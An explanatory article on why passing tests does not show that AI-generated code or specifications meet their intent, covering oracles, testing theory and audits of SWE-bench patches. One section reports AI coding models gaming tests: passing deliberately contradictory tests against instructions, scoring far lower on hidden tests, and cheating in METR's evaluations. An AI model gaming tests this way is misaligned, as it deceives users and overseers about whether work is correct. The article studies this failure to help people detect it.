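# Semantic review of AI-generated designs and specifications: why passing tests does not establish correctness

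## What does it mean to check a generated design, specification or program?

AI systems now produce program code, requirements documents, system diagrams, circuit descriptions, formal specifications and mathematical proofs that people used to write by hand. An artefact is any such piece of work. Most artefacts go through automatic checks before anyone relies on them. A compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of its language, and tests run the code on sample inputs to check whether the results are correct. An artefact can pass all these checks and still not do what its users wanted.

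Semantic review compares what an artefact means or does with the intent behind it. Intent covers everything the people who asked for the work need it to do, including what they never wrote down. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. This gap was a problem in software engineering long before AI. Lahiri argues that AI widens it because machines generate code faster than people can examine it, and because the code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests even when it is wrong.

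Google and GitHub, which both sell AI coding tools, have given figures for AI's share of coding work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on April 22, 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, counts pull requests, which are changes submitted for others to review. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that AI agents started more than 40% of them in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A pull request may change one line or ten thousand, so GitHub's figure does not measure the share of code that AI wrote, as Google's does. EconoTimes points out that nobody has measured that share for the industry as a whole.

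### From intent to check

A person starts with an intent and expresses it in a request. A person or, increasingly, the AI system then turns the request into a specification, which states in ordinary or formal language what the artefact must do. In casual use, the request often serves as the specification. A person or a machine then builds the artefact, and a check passes or rejects it. An error can enter at any of these steps, even when the others are done perfectly.

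Take the request "return the largest number in a list", and suppose an AI system answers with this program:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The program starts a running maximum, `best`, at 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. It passes its two tests, returning 7 for [5, 3, 7] and 2 for [2]. But for [-4, -2] it returns 0, which isn't in the list, instead of -2. Neither number is greater than 0, so `best` never changes. The error is in the program, not the request, and the tests didn't reveal it because both lists contain only positive numbers.

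The obvious repair is to start `best` at the first number in the list. But the repair changes what happens when the list is empty. The faulty version returns 0, while the repaired version stops with an error because there is no first number to start from. The request does not specify which is right, and experienced designers have made different choices. Python's built-in `max` function raises an error on an empty list, but the `MAX` function in the database language SQL returns a marker for a missing value. A shop that wants the size of its biggest sale each day might be happy with 0 for a day when it sold nothing. A controller that sets a safety limit from sensor readings should probably stop if no readings arrive. A reviewer cannot find the answer by studying the program and has to ask the people who requested it, who may not have thought about it yet.

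Requests leave out a lot in this way. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for "a file at /some/path" on a remote computer. The user doesn't mention the file's contents, its owner or who may open it, but probably has preferences about some of these.

A request can also have two complete readings. Lahiri gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". Applied to [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. If the user meant the second reading but the specification uses the first, the only error is in translating the request into the specification. The program can follow that specification exactly and pass every test derived from it, and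 the user still gets the wrong list.

Councilman and colleagues describe the chain precisely in terms of sets. Of all the programs that could be written in a given language, those that meet the user's intent form a set *U*. *U* usually has many members, because different programs can achieve the same end and because users tolerate some extra behaviour, such as installing a tool the machine already has. A program *p* is correct if and only if *p* ∈ *U*. A machine cannot test this directly, because *U* exists only in the user's mind, and neither can a user who cannot read the programming language. A machine can, however, test whether *p* belongs to *S*, the set of programs that satisfy a formal specification.

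If the specification accurately captures a good description, *S* should contain all of *U*, and usually more, because the description leaves out some of what the user intended. Any program in *S* but outside *U* passes the check and is still wrong. For the largest-number request, *S* might contain every program that handles non-empty lists correctly, while *U* contains only those that also handle an empty list correctly. But *S* containing *U* is an assumption, and it fails when someone formalises the wrong reading of the description. The specification then excludes programs the user would have accepted, as with the duplicates.

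### What each check compares with what

A syntactic check tests only the form of an artefact against the rules of its language. It establishes that code compiles, a specification parses or a diagram renders. The program that starts at 0 has no syntactic defect.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines testing as stimulating a system and observing its response. A stimulus may be an input or the contents of a database, and a response may be an output or the time the run took. A tester also needs a way to decide whether the response is right, such as a way to class the 0 returned for [-4, -2] as wrong. This is called a test oracle, a term that goes back to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle may be an expected value that a tester wrote down, a formal specification, an earlier version of the same program, or just a rule that a crash counts as failure.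 The crash rule would do badly on the largest-number example. It would pass the faulty program, which never crashes on a list of numbers, and flag the repaired one for crashing on the empty list, where stopping may be what the user wants.

Barr and colleagues define the "ground truth" as a perfect oracle, one that always gives the right answer, but note that nobody can know it outside the most trivial cases. Where no automatic oracle is adequate, the last source of the answer is a person who knows the informal expectations around the system. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as fallible aids that lead to two kinds of mistake: a miss, where the tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong, and a false alarm, where the tester believes it failed although it behaved properly.

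Researchers use "sound" and "complete" in opposite ways when describing these errors. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid program, and complete if it rejects the wrong ones. "Weak" and "over-strict" are clearer terms. A weak specification accepts some wrong results, and an over-strict specification rejects some correct ones.

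Tests cover finitely many inputs. A proof is a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its formal specification on every input the specification covers, and a verifier is software that checks the proof. Runtime checks are conditions that the computer evaluates each time the program runs in real use, so they catch a violation only when one occurs. None of these methods checks whether the specification, or the expected output, is itself correct. A program can therefore be proved to meet a specification that is wrong. For example, the program that starts at 0 would satisfy a specification that required only that no number in the list exceed the result, because 0 is larger than both -4 and -2.

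Unlike these, semantic review compares the work with the intent itself. The reviewer may use tests and proofs as evidence, and may review a specification rather than a program.

| Check | What it compares | The program that starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic check | The artefact's form with the rules of its language | Passes |
| Tests on [5, 3, 7] and [2] | Behaviour on those two inputs with the expected outputs | Passes |
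| Proof | Behaviour on all covered inputs with a formal specification | Passes or fails depending on the specification |
| Semantic review | Meaning or behaviour with the intent | Should fail on negative numbers, and should raise the question of the empty list |

### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. According to NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification shows that a product complies with its requirements, down to each "shall" statement. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment and meets the expectations of the customer and other stakeholders.

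Verification and validation use the same techniques. NASA lists test, analysis, inspection and demonstration under both, so knowing that someone tested a product isn't enough to tell which one they did. Suppose the written requirement were to return the largest number in a non-empty list of positive numbers. The version that starts at 0 meets that requirement, and a verifier could prove it. But the program fails validation if people need it for winter temperatures, because it returns 0 when every temperature is below zero.

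Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, argued that an engineer who turns an arbitrary set of specifications into a program that satisfies them has done only part of the job. The engineer also has a professional duty to help develop an appropriate specification and make sure the result is useful to people. He describes an order-processing project whose programmers did exemplary structured work, deducing the system from the top down, but had not spent enough effort on defining what the top should be. The finished system was slower, more error-prone and more frustrating than the clumsy manual procedure it replaced.

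Intent also changes during development. Boehm cites an IBM software organisation where the average project's requirements changed by 25% during development. That figure is nearly fifty years old and comes from one organisation, but the problem is general. A specification that matched the intent when someone approved it may no longer match it when the check runs.

More precise language helps with part of this. Boehm compares informal, formatted and formal specifications. Informal ones use ordinary prose, which anyone can read but which is easy to misunderstand. Formatted ones follow a standard layout but still let an author use a word such as "mode" without defining it. Formal ones have a mathematically exact meaning, which removes nearly all such ambiguity but requires considerable training and time. Even a formal specification can state the wrong requirement precisely, and Lahiri points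 out that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct.

Semantic review is a form of validation, and it can begin before the product is finished. NASA advises validating in every phase, on models as well as end products, because changing direction costs less early on. A reviewer who reads the specification for the largest-number program and asks about empty lists is validating before any code exists.

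### Syntactic, semantic and pragmatic quality

Much of this vocabulary developed around programs, which can be run. Requirements documents and business process diagrams often cannot, so people who work with such models needed another way to describe what makes them good. Odd Ivar Lindland, Guttorm Sindre and Arne Sølvberg published an influential scheme for this in 1994. Krogstie, Sindre and Lindland (2013) recall in *20 Years of Quality of Models* that it took shape after two colleagues with degrees in linguistics suggested borrowing that field's division between syntax, semantics and pragmatics.

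The scheme treats a model as a set of statements, both those it makes outright and those that follow from them, and compares this set with three others. Krogstie, Lindland and Sindre, in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Quality in Requirements Engineering* (1995), set out the comparisons as follows:

- Syntactic quality is the match between the model and its language. A statement in the model that the language does not allow is a syntactic error.
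- Semantic quality is the match between the model and the domain, which here means all the statements that would be correct and relevant for the problem at hand. A statement in the model but outside the domain is invalid. A domain statement that the model lacks makes it incomplete.
- Pragmatic quality is the match between the model and what its audience takes it to contain. If the two differ, somebody has misunderstood the model.

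The scheme was meant for conceptual models, but it easily applies to the small program too. Starting the maximum at 0 amounts to stating that the result is never negative, which is invalid. A specification that omits the empty list is incomplete. A reader who thinks `best = 0` is a harmless starting value, and believes that the program returns the largest number in any list, has made a pragmatic error.

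Lindland, Sindre and Sølvberg did not expect anyone to reach perfect validity or completeness, so they set the goal at feasible levels, where the drawbacks of removing another invalid statement or adding another missing one would outweigh the benefits. Krogstie and colleagues advise dealing with syntactic quality before evaluating semantic quality. This order is sensible, but it means that a clean compile, which comes early in the process, establishes little because semantic quality has yet to be evaluated.

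The 1995 paper pointed out that nobody can compare a model directly with its domain, because the domain is an ideal that no participant fully knows. In every form of semantic review, reviewers instead compare their own reading of the model with their own knowledge of the problem. Krogstie and colleagues call the result perceived semantic quality, and either the reading or the knowledge may be faulty. A reviewer who overlooks the effect of `best = 0`, and who has only ever thought of lists of prices, will conclude that the program fits its purpose.

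## What does a passing test suite establish?

A reviewer can misread a program, but running it produces output that anyone can see. A test suite is a set of such runs, each marked as a pass or a fail. How much a passing suite establishes depends on which inputs the testers chose and how they knew what the outputs should be.

### Testing by sampling

The classic argument about inputs comes from Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (around 1970). His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs of such numbers, or about 18 million billion. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would therefore perform almost none of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed the circuit to be right for all of them because nobody knew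 in advance which few they would use.

Dijkstra concluded that anyone who treats a multiplier as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, can do no more than "testing by sampling", which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. From this he drew his often-repeated corollary that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

Faster computers have not removed the problem. At a billion multiplications a second, one processor would finish Dijkstra's list in about seven months. But ordinary computers now multiply 64-bit numbers, which form 2^128 pairs. Multiplying every pair would take about 10^19 years, even at a trillion a second.

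*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the corollary has exceptions. If a function has few enough possible inputs, a tester can run them all. For example, there are about 7.3 million dates within 10,000 years of today, and a computer can test them all in seconds. If the expected answers are right, passing every test shows that the function is correct for those dates.

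### When would a finite suite be conclusive?

A much smaller suite could in principle do the same work. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates their idea in logic. Let *D* be the set of all inputs, and let OK(*d*) mean that the program behaves correctly on input *d*. A test *T* is a subset of *D*, and it succeeds if OK(*t*) holds for every *t* in *T*. A criterion is a rule for choosing tests, such as "execute every line of the program at least once". Two properties of a criterion matter:

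- It is reliable if all the tests that satisfy it agree, so that either every one succeeds or every one fails.
- It is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test that satisfies the criterion fails.

Suppose a criterion is both reliable and valid, and one test that satisfies it succeeds. If the program were wrong on any input, validity would guarantee that another test satisfying the criterion fails. But reliability means that all tests satisfying the criterion give the same result, so no such failing test can exist. The program is therefore correct on every input.

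The proof is short, and the difficulty lies in finding such a criterion. Take a program that decides whether a year is a leap year:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A leap-year program that answers yes whenever the year is divisible by 4 is right about 2000 but wrong about 1900 and 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The criterion "choose years between 1901 and 2099" is reliable but not valid for this program, because every such test succeeds. "Choose any years" is valid, because a test that includes 1900 fails, but it isn't reliable, because a test on 2023 and 2024 succeeds. "Include a century year that is not divisible by 400" is both, but to write that rule, a tester must already know about the exception that the programmer forgot.

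Measuring how much of the code the tests execute doesn't help here. The function has one line and no branches, so a single test on 2024 executes all of it. Coverage measures only code that exists, so it doesn't reveal a missing condition. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example why covering every statement, or even every path through a program, is usually not enough.

Bougé concludes that testing is a special case of proving. Someone has to argue that the chosen tests are adequate, and a computer then completes the proof by running them. The argument always needs an assumption about the untested inputs. Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand suggested dividing the inputs into classes such that if the program is right on any member of a class, it is right on all of them. For a leap-year check, the years fall into four natural classes, represented by 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000. But whether one year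 can stand for its class depends on the program as well as the calendar. A program with a special case for 1900 and none for 2100 would pass all four tests but get 2100 wrong.

### Who says the output is right?

All this assumes that testers have a perfect oracle for OK(*d*), meaning they can always tell whether the program's output for *d* is correct. Weyuker examined that assumption in 1982, in work on programs that are hard to test because they lack an oracle. Bougé concludes from this work that a usable test can contain only finitely many cases, and that someone must be able to decide whether the output is correct in each. Often nobody can. For example, people write a weather model because they don't already know tomorrow's weather, so they have no correct answer to compare with its forecast when they run it.

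Testing research has made more progress on generating inputs than on judging outputs. Barr and colleagues describe nearly four decades of work on generating test inputs automatically, and observe that none of it addresses whether the outputs are correct.

Partial oracles help when the right answers are unknown. Metamorphic testing, for example, checks known relations between outputs instead of the outputs themselves. Leap years repeat every 400 years, so the program must give the same answer for 1900 and 2300. It does, but it wrongly calls both leap years. Its outputs satisfy this relation for every input, so a tester who checked only the relation would never find the fault.

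A test's expected answer may also be wrong for the program's purpose. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year because an earlier spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, did so, and Microsoft wanted the two programs to number dates alike. A test of Excel that followed the real calendar, in which 1900 was not a leap year, would therefore expect the wrong result.

The software that runs tests and reports their results can itself be faulty. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, report that when Qi and colleagues re-ran archived patches from early repair programs, some did not give the results that the tests had supposedly confirmed. In one setup, for PHP, the interpreter under repair helped judge its own tests. Wu and colleagues also note that a test can execute a changed line without checking the behaviour the line affects. Running more tests of that kind samples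 more behaviour but does not make the verdicts more reliable.

### What 300 passes are worth

Passing tests support a numerical bound on a program's failure rate in one situation, when the tester draws the inputs at random from real use and the oracle never misses an error. If the program fails on a fraction *p* of such inputs, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after *n* passes and no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

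With 300 passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The 95% means that a program that failed on 1% of real inputs would pass all 300 random tests only about one time in twenty. A program that people use 100,000 times a day could still fail nearly a thousand times daily within that bound. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million passes.

If users asked about years spread evenly over the centuries, the leap-year program would be wrong for 3 years in every 400, or 0.75%. It would then pass all 300 tests in a random sample about one time in ten. If users asked only about years between 1901 and 2099, its failure rate would be zero, and every test drawn from that use would pass. Those results would be accurate for present use, but they would not reveal that the program gets 2100 wrong.

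A failure rate also measures only how often a program fails, regardless of how serious each failure is. Suppose year-end reports make up 1% of the work a bank's program does. Three hundred tests drawn at random from that work would include about three year-end reports on average, but there is a 5% chance they would include none, so a program that got every year-end report wrong could pass.

Programmers usually test cases that occur to them, inputs that caused trouble before, and values at the edges of the permitted range, rather than a random sample of real use. This can work better than random sampling. One hand-picked test on the year 1900 exposes a fault that 300 random years might miss. But the 3/*n* formula no longer applies, because nobody knows how the chosen cases relate to the ones users will bring. Three hundred hand-picked passes may therefore be stronger evidence than 300 random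 ones, or much weaker. New software also has no real use to sample from yet.

### From a pass to a probability

Someone who receives a generated program that passed its tests usually wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That depends on the tests and on how often the system generates correct programs for this kind of task.

Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and catches 80% of wrong ones. If 60 of 100 programs for fairly easy tasks are correct, all 60 pass, along with 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so 88% of the 68 passing programs are correct. If only 10 of 100 programs for hard tasks are correct, those 10 pass along with 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so 36% of the 28 passing programs are correct.

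The tests are equally good in both cases. By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by five, because a correct program is five times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Odds of 6 to 4 become 30 to 4 (about 88%), and odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9 (about 36%). For a passing program on the hard tasks to be 99% likely to be correct, the tests would have to catch about 99.9% of wrong programs.

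AI systems can also try again. Suppose the system makes a fresh attempt after each failure, without learning from it, and delivers the first program that passes. For a single task, this doesn't change the chance that the delivered program is correct. Of every 100 attempts at a hard task, 72 fail and are discarded. The system delivers one of the other 28, of which 10 are correct, so the chance is still 36%.

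What changes is the mix of tasks. With one attempt each, most of the hard tasks fail the tests and somebody notices. With unlimited attempts they all get through eventually. For 100 easy and 100 hard tasks the totals are as follows:

| | One attempt per task | Retry until something passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks: programs that pass | 68, of which 60 correct | 100, of which 88 correct |
| Hard tasks: programs that pass | 28, of which 10 correct | 100, of which 36 correct |
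| Share of all passing programs that are correct | 73% | 62% |

Compared with single attempts, retrying raises the number of correct programs from 70 to 124, but it also raises the number of wrong programs that pass the tests from 26 to 76. After retries, every task has a passing result.

### When the tests become the target

These calculations assume that the system wrote each program without using the tests as a guide. But coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code in a loop, usually run the tests, look at what failed and change the program until it passes.

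In the earlier example of 100 easy tasks, 32 wrong programs failed the tests. Suppose the agent revises all 32 until they pass, but only half of the revisions fix the real fault and the rest just satisfy the tests. The number of correct programs rises from 60 to 76. But all 100 programs now pass, so the chance that a passing program is correct falls from 88% to 76%. To keep it at 88%, 28 of the 32 revisions would have to be real repairs. An 80% catch rate measured on programs that weren't fitted to the tests is therefore of little use for judging programs revised until they pass.

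The 3/*n* bound fails for the same reason. Once an agent has used 300 random inputs to revise its program, those inputs are no longer a fair sample, and the tester needs 300 new ones. Wu and colleagues separate the tests an agent can see while it searches for a patch from those reserved for the final assessment. They want the content and results of the reserved tests withheld until the choice of patch is final. Even this may not be enough if the reserved tests come from a public project, because they may have been in the model's training data.

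Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was for. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures it without requiring anyone to judge each program. The researchers altered tests to contradict the written task and told the models to follow the task. A program that did so could not pass, so every pass meant that the model had violated its instructions. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source projects, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For SWE-bench, the researchers also discarded any task whose accepted fix passed the altered tests.

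OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which a single test had a wrong expected answer. It passed 54% of those in which the tests contradicted one another, and only 2.9% of contest problems with one wrong expected answer. On contest problems with contradictory tests, its pass rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% when it was told to stop and report flawed tests. On SWE-bench, strict instructions reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%, but giving the model an explicit way to hand the task back to a person reduced it to 9%. Hiding the tests brought the pass rates of the models tested close to zero, but they also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

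The experiment gave 2025 models tasks they could not pass honestly, so 76% is not the share of ordinary passes obtained by violating instructions. It does show that a model can violate clear instructions to pass tests, and that the rate depends as much on the setup as on the model.

In ordinary work an honest solution usually exists. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Weco AI, gave agents 30 large programming tasks. Each task had a working reference program, which showed that it could be done. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, but not the tests that used those features together, as real users would. For a database, one visible test might join tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

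Nearly every agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points for some tasks with more than 25,000 lines. More capable models had smaller gaps, and longer searches did not reliably close them.

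Zhao and colleagues interpret the whole gap as reward hacking because the hidden tests add no new requirements. That seems too strong. An agent that builds each feature competently but can't make the features work together would show the same gap without having gamed anything. Either way, someone who relies on the visible tests will overestimate how well the program works.

The same problem now affects attempts to measure the models themselves. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it ran over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.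 By cheating it means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. The estimate depends on what one does with those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

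None of these options is neutral. Counting the runs as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have managed some of the tasks without cheating. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

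### What tests are good for

Tests take little effort, and a computer can repeat them after every change. They are very good at exposing regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work.

Bougé observes that success and failure in testing are not symmetrical, since a single failure proves the program wrong, provided that the oracle is right. In the hard-task example, the tests eliminate 72 of the 90 wrong programs, which leaves a reviewer 28 programs to examine instead of 100. Better tests also seem to produce better programs. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Smith and colleagues on small programs, in which stronger tests during repair were associated with better results on independent tests afterwards. Novice programmers in those experiments also overfitted to the tests, so overfitting is not limited to machines.

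Writing tests is useful even before anyone runs them. Goodenough and Gerhart found that the analysis needed to define reliable tests also helps to check a program's design and specification. For example, someone choosing test years for the leap-year program has to ask what the rule for century years is, and may discover that the specification doesn't include it.

All of this supports running tests on everything and working to improve them, but also relying less on a pass when the work is new. Regression tests are strong partly because they avoid the oracle problem by taking the earlier version's behaviour as correct, and a new feature has no earlier version. Regression tests also preserve the earlier version's errors. Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, for example, and a good regression suite for it would reject a version that corrected this.

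## How often does generated code pass its tests and still behave wrongly?

Researchers have estimated how often this happens by re-examining generated code that passed its tests. Most study patches (changes to an existing program) because public collections of software faults also include developers' fixes. They call a patch plausible if it passes its tests, whether or not it is correct.

Studies estimate that anywhere from about 5% to more than 50% of plausible patches (those that pass the tests) are wrong. Much of that spread comes from differences in which patches the studies counted and how they decided that a patch was wrong.

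### Overfitting in automatic program repair

Program repair tools existed well before today's language models. Early ones tried many variations on the faulty code and kept those that passed the tests, known as plausible patches. In 2015, Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches they studied only deleted functionality, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025). For example, deleting a check that crashes stops the crash, and the tests still pass unless one of them needs the check. Martinez and colleagues inspected 84 plausible patches for Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java programs, and found only 11 correct.

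In experiments also from 2015, Smith and colleagues found overfitting, where a patch passed the tests that guided the repair but did not meet the requirement behind them. Wu and colleagues report that making the patches smaller did not eliminate the problem. They also describe work by Long and Rinard, who found that plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A wider search could therefore produce fewer correct repairs, because the tool accepted a wrong patch before it reached a correct one.

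Language models also produce plausible patches that are wrong. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair system built at Oracle Labs. Using Meta's Llama-3.1 405B model, the system produced plausible patches for 75 of 257 faults from Defects4J. The researchers closely examined a few of these patches and found that some were wrong.

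One of the faults was in a Java library that reads the options people type on a command line. The faulty code turns text into a number. The developers' fix returns a `Long`, Java's type for large whole numbers, if the text has no decimal point, and a `Double`, a type that allows fractions, if it has one. The generated patch always returns a `Double`. The relevant tests check only a number with a decimal point, 4.5, so they cannot tell the two versions apart:

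| Text typed by the user | Developers' fix | Generated patch |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (tested) | `Double` 4.5 | `Double` 4.5 |
| 3 (not tested) | `Long` 3 | `Double` 3.0 |
| 9007199254740993 (not tested) | `Long` 9007199254740993 | `Double` 9007199254740992 |

A program that expects a `Long` would stop with an error when it received 3.0. The last row is worse because nothing crashes. A `Double` cannot hold every whole number of that size, so the patch changes the final digit, and a long account number could then point to a different account. A single test on the text "3" would have exposed the fault.

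The model also wrote a formal specification for this code, with the same gap. The specification compares the result with the text only after converting both to `Double`, so it accepts the generated patch.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Most recent audits use SWE-bench, which contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or change request) that the project's developers resolved with a pull request. An AI agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its patch.

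The grading software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

The patch must pass every test in both groups. The grading software does not compare it directly with the reference solution, which is the developers' own fix. This is sensible because a fault usually has several good fixes. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 were written differently from the developers' versions, some of them in a different part of the program.

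SWE-bench Lite has 300 of the original SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, which has 500, in 2024 after hiring 93 developers to remove tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. SWE-Bench Pro applies a similar method to larger changes in several programming languages, and its public part has 731 tasks.

In all of these, most of the tests come from developers who wrote them to check one fix and had no reason to anticipate the mistakes someone else's fix might contain. Wang and colleagues also found that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers' pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a feature that other files test.

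### What 877 passing patches contained

Wang and colleagues examined the 877 plausible patches that three leading agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, had produced for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests instead of just the selected test files, and found that 68 patches (7.8%) broke something the developers already had a test for. This count excludes patches that failed only formatting checks, such as those for trailing spaces.

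They then built PatchDiff, a tool for differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same input and reports where they behave differently. PatchDiff gives the language model GPT-4o mini the generated patch and the reference solution, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Of these 260 patches, 215 had passed all the developers' tests.

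Different behaviour may still be acceptable, so the researchers examined a sample of 77 flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 resolved the issue but broke something else. One of these was for SymPy, a mathematics library that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The patch removed the false error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points that did have them. Another six patches fixed only part of the problem, three made harmful changes unrelated to it, and two contained plain programming errors in code that the tests never ran.

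In one of the uncertain cases, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib reported a crash when saving a figure in a form that Python could reload. The crash came from the canvas, the object that displays the figure. The generated patch saves and reloads the figure without its canvas, while the developers' fix keeps the canvas available. The user described only the crash, so the report doesn't settle whether a reloaded figure needs its canvas.

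Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the plausible patches were wrong. In their sample, 22 of 77 patches were incorrect, and applying that share to all 260 flagged patches gives about 74. They add 23 patches that had failed the developers' tests but were not among the 260. The total is about 97 of the 877 plausible patches, enough to lower the agents' scores by about six percentage points on average.

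This estimate counts none of the 51 uncertain patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The sample is also small, and the researchers put its margin of error at about 9 percentage points. That alone turns the 11% into a range of roughly 8% to 14%.

More careful reading would not narrow the gap between 11% and 31% much, because the missing information isn't in the code or the issue. Somebody has to decide what the software should do in these cases, as with the empty list in the largest-number program. Until then, the reported error rate depends on how the researchers classify them. The 11% is best read as the share that two careful readers could show to be wrong, and it excludes errors that neither testing method exposed.

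### Adding stronger tests

Other researchers have tried to improve the benchmark's tests so that wrong patches fail automatically. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write new tests and ran them on the reference solutions and on plausible patches from the December 2024 leaderboards. Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed.

One task was to make the plotting library Seaborn handle missing data when fitting a curve to pairs of x and y values. The original test had values missing from both x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removed the missing values from each list separately, then stopped with an error if the lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

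The new tests showed that 36 tasks had inadequate tests. Among the affected tasks, 170 of 599 plausible patches (28%) were wrong in SWE-bench Lite, as were 92 of 584 (16%) in SWE-bench Verified. These percentages cover only tasks found to have weak tests, so they do not apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in the grading software, which reads test results from a text log and misread entries that ran over two lines. In one task it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Fixing the fault exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. The new tests and the fix together exposed 176 wrong patches in Lite and 169 in Verified. The scores on the Lite leaderboard add up to about 3,400 plausible patches, so roughly 5% were wrong by this count.

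*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), also led by Boxi Yu, is a larger audit of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers used GPT-5 to write tests for the parts of each program that the reference solution affects. The model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that could pass the existing tests, along with new tests to catch them. The researchers ran the resulting tests on 11,041 plausible patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025.

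The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8%. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Weak tests can therefore change how agents rank as well as inflate their scores.

Yu, Cao and colleagues examined 100 of the newly rejected patches and sorted them by the kind of error:

| Error | Patches out of 100 |
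|---|---|
| Logic error: the patch follows a wrong rule | 47 |
| Incomplete fix: the patch handles the main case but misses others | 35 |
| Wrong type of data | 7 |
| Error at the edge of a permitted range | 6 |
| Result off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

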